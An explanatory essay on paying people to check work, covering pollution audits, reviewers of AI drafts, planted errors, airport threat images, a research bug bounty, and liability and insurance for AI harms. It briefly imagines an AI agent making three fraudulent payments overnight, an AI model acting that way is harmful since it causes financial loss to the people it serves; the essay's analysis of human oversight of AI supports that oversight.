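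Two comparisons offer clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution at new-system plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, with no similar rise at the other plants. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants after a recent repeat measurement at one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could explain the results.

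Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimate that taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, including what plants spent on reducing pollution. The researchers estimate the benefits at $7,300 but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the results could fade if auditors colluded with the people repeating their measurements.

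A state could try something similar with the doctors who approve insurance denials, assigning them at random, paying them from a levy on insurers and having other doctors recheck one denial in five. This would probably work less well than in Gujarat, because two competent doctors are more likely to disagree about whether a treatment is necessary than two readings of the dust in a chimney are to differ.

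### Paying someone to watch a reliable AI

Repeat measurements exposed many false reports in Gujarat because false reports were common. Someone who supervises a good AI system has far fewer errors to find. As a result, the more reliable the AI becomes, the more it costs to keep a person vigilant, a problem Bastani and Cachon call the "human-AI contracting paradox."

Suppose a careful check takes $5 worth of a reviewer's effort and catches 80% of errors. Her employer can't see whether she reads a draft, so it pays her a bonus for every draft that turns out to be correct. If the AI makes an error with probability p, reading the draft raises her chance of earning the bonus by 0.8 × p. Reading is worthwhile for her only if

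0.8 × p × bonus ≥ $5.

| Chance of an AI error | Bonus needed per correct draft | Drafts that earn the bonus unread |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $62.50 | 90% |
| 1% | $625 | 99% |
| 0.1% | $6,250 | 99.9% |

With a 1% chance of error, the employer would pay about $624 per draft to get $5 worth of effort. Nearly all of that money goes to the reviewer for drafts that were already correct. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Insights, a rational employer may delay using the AI, let it work unsupervised and accept some failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

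Yin and colleagues state the assumptions behind Bastani and Cachon's result, which they treat as a special case of their own. The reviewer cares only about money and effort, and she knows how often the AI errs. Her employer cannot observe her effort. Her pay depends only on whether the finished work is right, and it can't be negative.

The cost depends heavily on the last two assumptions. If the employer could fine her $625 for each faulty draft, it could get careful checks for about $6.25 per draft, enough to cover her effort and the occasional fine for a missed error. Few employees would accept this contract. The employer could instead pay her $625 for each AI error she corrects, which would cost only $5 per draft on average. This bug bounty falls outside the proof because it rewards the correction rather than the correctness of the finished draft. But she would wait an average of 125 drafts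 between payments, and someone would have to confirm each error.

Knowing where the AI tends to fail also helps. If 1,000 drafts contain 10 errors, all in the 100 drafts about foreign tax, the error rate in those drafts is 10%. The necessary bonus falls to $62.50, and the reviewer can skip the other 900 drafts. Wharton AI & Analytics Insights therefore recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

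Professional pride or fear of a lawsuit could make a real reviewer more careful than the model predicts. Yin and colleagues tested their ideas on survey and protein data, but they simulated the workers' effort.

### Errors planted on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose that employers insert errors into a small random share of the AI's output and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If 5% of drafts contain a planted error, a bonus of $125 makes the $5 check worthwhile. The bonuses cost $5 per draft on average, however rare the AI's own errors become. Ordinary spot checks wouldn't make checking worthwhile, because the AI would have got nearly all the sampled drafts right anyway.

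Planted errors also let an employer measure vigilance. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate for errors of that kind is about 70%.

For years, airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if she sees a threat. The software then tells her whether the threat was planted. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores are too low, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the scores.

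Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. In earlier evidence, one set of data showed a modest correlation and another showed none.

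A screener needed about 100 planted images before her score was reliable enough for a first impression. By the formula the researchers used, a decision affecting her job would need roughly 170 to 390. The images also had to be hard enough, because scores barely distinguish between screeners when nearly all of them catch nearly every image. All the screeners worked with planted images, so the study can't show whether the images made them more vigilant.

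Assessing document reviewers would take much longer than assessing airport screeners. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so a screener saw 100 of these threats in about 3,400 bags. A reviewer who reads eight drafts a day, 5% of them with planted errors, would need 250 working days to see 100 such drafts. An employer could measure a team of 20 in less than three weeks but would learn only the team's average.

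Planted errors must also resemble real ones. In one study, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that people corrected in the AI's past output. The employer must remove any planted errors that reviewers miss, since a wrong dose inserted as a test could otherwise reach a patient.

### Paying researchers to find mistakes

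The University of Bern's ERROR programme pays people to look for real errors in published papers. The psychologists Malte Elson and Ruben Arslan launched it in early 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs, or about $285,000 (George Washington University, *European Academics Seeking Investigators*, 2024). According to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, science now relies on motivated individuals who happen to spot mistakes and who have little to gain and much to lose by doing so.

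The programme chooses highly cited papers, starting with the social and behavioural sciences. It pays a specialist up to 1,000 francs to check a paper, even if she finds nothing. Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science* adds that she gets a bonus for any errors, up to 2,500 francs, with the largest bonuses for errors serious enough to cause a major correction or a retraction. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, she writes a report and a supervisor evaluates it.

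curl's bounty paid nothing for an honest search that found no flaw, and anyone could submit a guess. ERROR avoids a flood of guesses by choosing the papers and paying for the search. The price is that it also pays for checks that find nothing.

Progress was slow at first. In mid-2024, The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported one completed review and 12 under way. One review is too little evidence to judge how many errors the payments uncover. Elson was still presenting the programme in April 2026, in a talk listed in the *Global metascience seminar monitor* (2026). A paper is reviewed only if its authors agree, and they receive a small fee for taking part. Authors who suspect a mistake in their paper can refuse, so the programme's results may understate how common errors are.

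If each review costs 2,500 francs in total, the fund can pay for 100 papers. Paying even 1,000 francs for each of the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would cost more than 40 million francs. Payments of this size make sense for influential papers or a small random sample. The University of Bern notes that a full accounting must also include the cost of leaving errors in the literature.

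A firm can reward people for finding errors without paying them per error. Fahn and Li suggest promoting people who catch subtle errors or challenge plausible but wrong conclusions. They argue that firms now reward visible output, which AI has made easy to produce, while careful checking goes largely unnoticed.

### Making someone pay for the harm

An employer has little reason to offer any of these rewards if errors don't hurt it. Liability gives the employer a reason by making it pay for harm. A contract dispute can have a similar effect. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that contained apparent AI errors, including citations to papers that did not exist.

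Economists often recommend placing a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a fault in an AI bookkeeping tool could harm 1,000 customers. The vendor could find the fault with a $20,000 test, while the customers would spend $100 each, or $100,000 in total, to protect themselves. Making the vendor liable encourages it to run the test. But if the tool pays an invoice that only the customer could have recognised as fraudulent, the customer can check more cheaply and should bear at least part of the loss.

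In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana model how to share liability between an AI manufacturer, which chooses how accurate to make its system, and a user, who chooses how much effort to put into her own investigation. The user may have automation bias, in which case the threat of paying for the harm may not make her check more carefully.

Contracts can also move the loss away from the party best placed to prevent it. In *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed*, lawandkoffee imagines an AI agent that makes three fraudulent payments overnight. The vendor's contract limits its liability to one month's subscription. If the subscription costs $2,000 and the payments total $300,000, the vendor bears less than 1% of the loss.

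Even without such a contract, liability can fail. Suppose a company's AI product has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a $20,000 check would prevent it:

| Situation | Company's expected loss without the check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm at once | $100,000 | Yes |
| It has only $500,000 in assets | $5,000 | No |
| Victims trace the harm to it one time in ten | $10,000 | No |
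| It pays after 40 years, discounted at 5% a year | About $14,000 | No |

Compulsory insurance, which Catalini, Hui and Wu propose for the more autonomous commercial agents, mainly addresses the problem of small assets. An insurer that must cover the full $10 million has a reason to charge companies less if they check their products. But the insurer needs to distinguish real checks from nominal ones, perhaps by asking for the results of tests with planted errors. If it charges everyone the same premium, insured companies have less reason to check than they did without insurance. Insurance also does little about untraced harm, because nobody files a claim for it.

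Liability can also fall on someone who can't prevent the harm. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), people who supervise AI agents need to understand the system, see what it does, control it and intervene in time. If they lack the authority or resources, they risk becoming "liability sponges". To protect overloaded reviewers, who are in a similar position, Naito proposes in *Flow-by-Flow* scoring each submission by features that software can count, such as pages, claims and references, and capping the total that reviewers receive. Like a submission fee, this puts some of the burden on the person submitting the work.

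### What insurers and lawmakers have done

Some insurers have tried to avoid AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. In 2025, by contrast, the company Armilla began offering insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses a tool before insuring it, and it has a reason to find faults because they could lead to claims.

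The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive still covers AI because it treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, people can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as money lost when a lawsuit fails because of an invented citation.

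Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This could matter most for agents, which ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) describes as able to achieve complex goals with limited direct supervision. AB 316 and the EU directive both make it harder for a company to avoid paying when something goes wrong, though neither specifies how much checking to do.

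### How people could game each arrangement

Each of these arrangements also creates an opportunity to collect the reward, or avoid the loss, without finding errors:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who pays | What is rewarded | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New audits in Gujarat | An auditor assigned at random | A central pool | Readings close to the repeat measurements | Collude with the person repeating them |
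| Bonus for correct work | An employee | The employer | Drafts that turn out to be right | Approve everything unread |
| Planted errors | An employee | The employer | Catching the planted errors | Learn to recognise them, or flag everything |
| ERROR | A specialist | The University of Bern | The check itself, plus any errors found | Skim the paper, or exaggerate a minor error |
| Liability and insurance | The company at risk, or its insurer | The company, through damages or premiums | Avoiding claims | Hide errors, keep few assets, or shift the loss by contract |

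*Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites Campbell's Law, which holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. For example, a reviewer who flags all 100 drafts catches the five planted errors and earns $625 in bonuses without reading anything. If the employer deducts $10 for each false alarm, the other 95 flags cost her up to $950. But if the deduction is too large, she may not report a real error when she is unsure.

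The number of errors that reviewers report can also mislead managers. Naito points out that institutions see only the errors someone detects. If 10,000 drafts contain 100 errors, careful reviewers who catch 80% report 80 errors, while careless ones who catch 20% report 20. A manager who wants to see fewer reported errors would therefore prefer the careless team. Planting a known number of errors in the drafts would reveal each team's catch rate.
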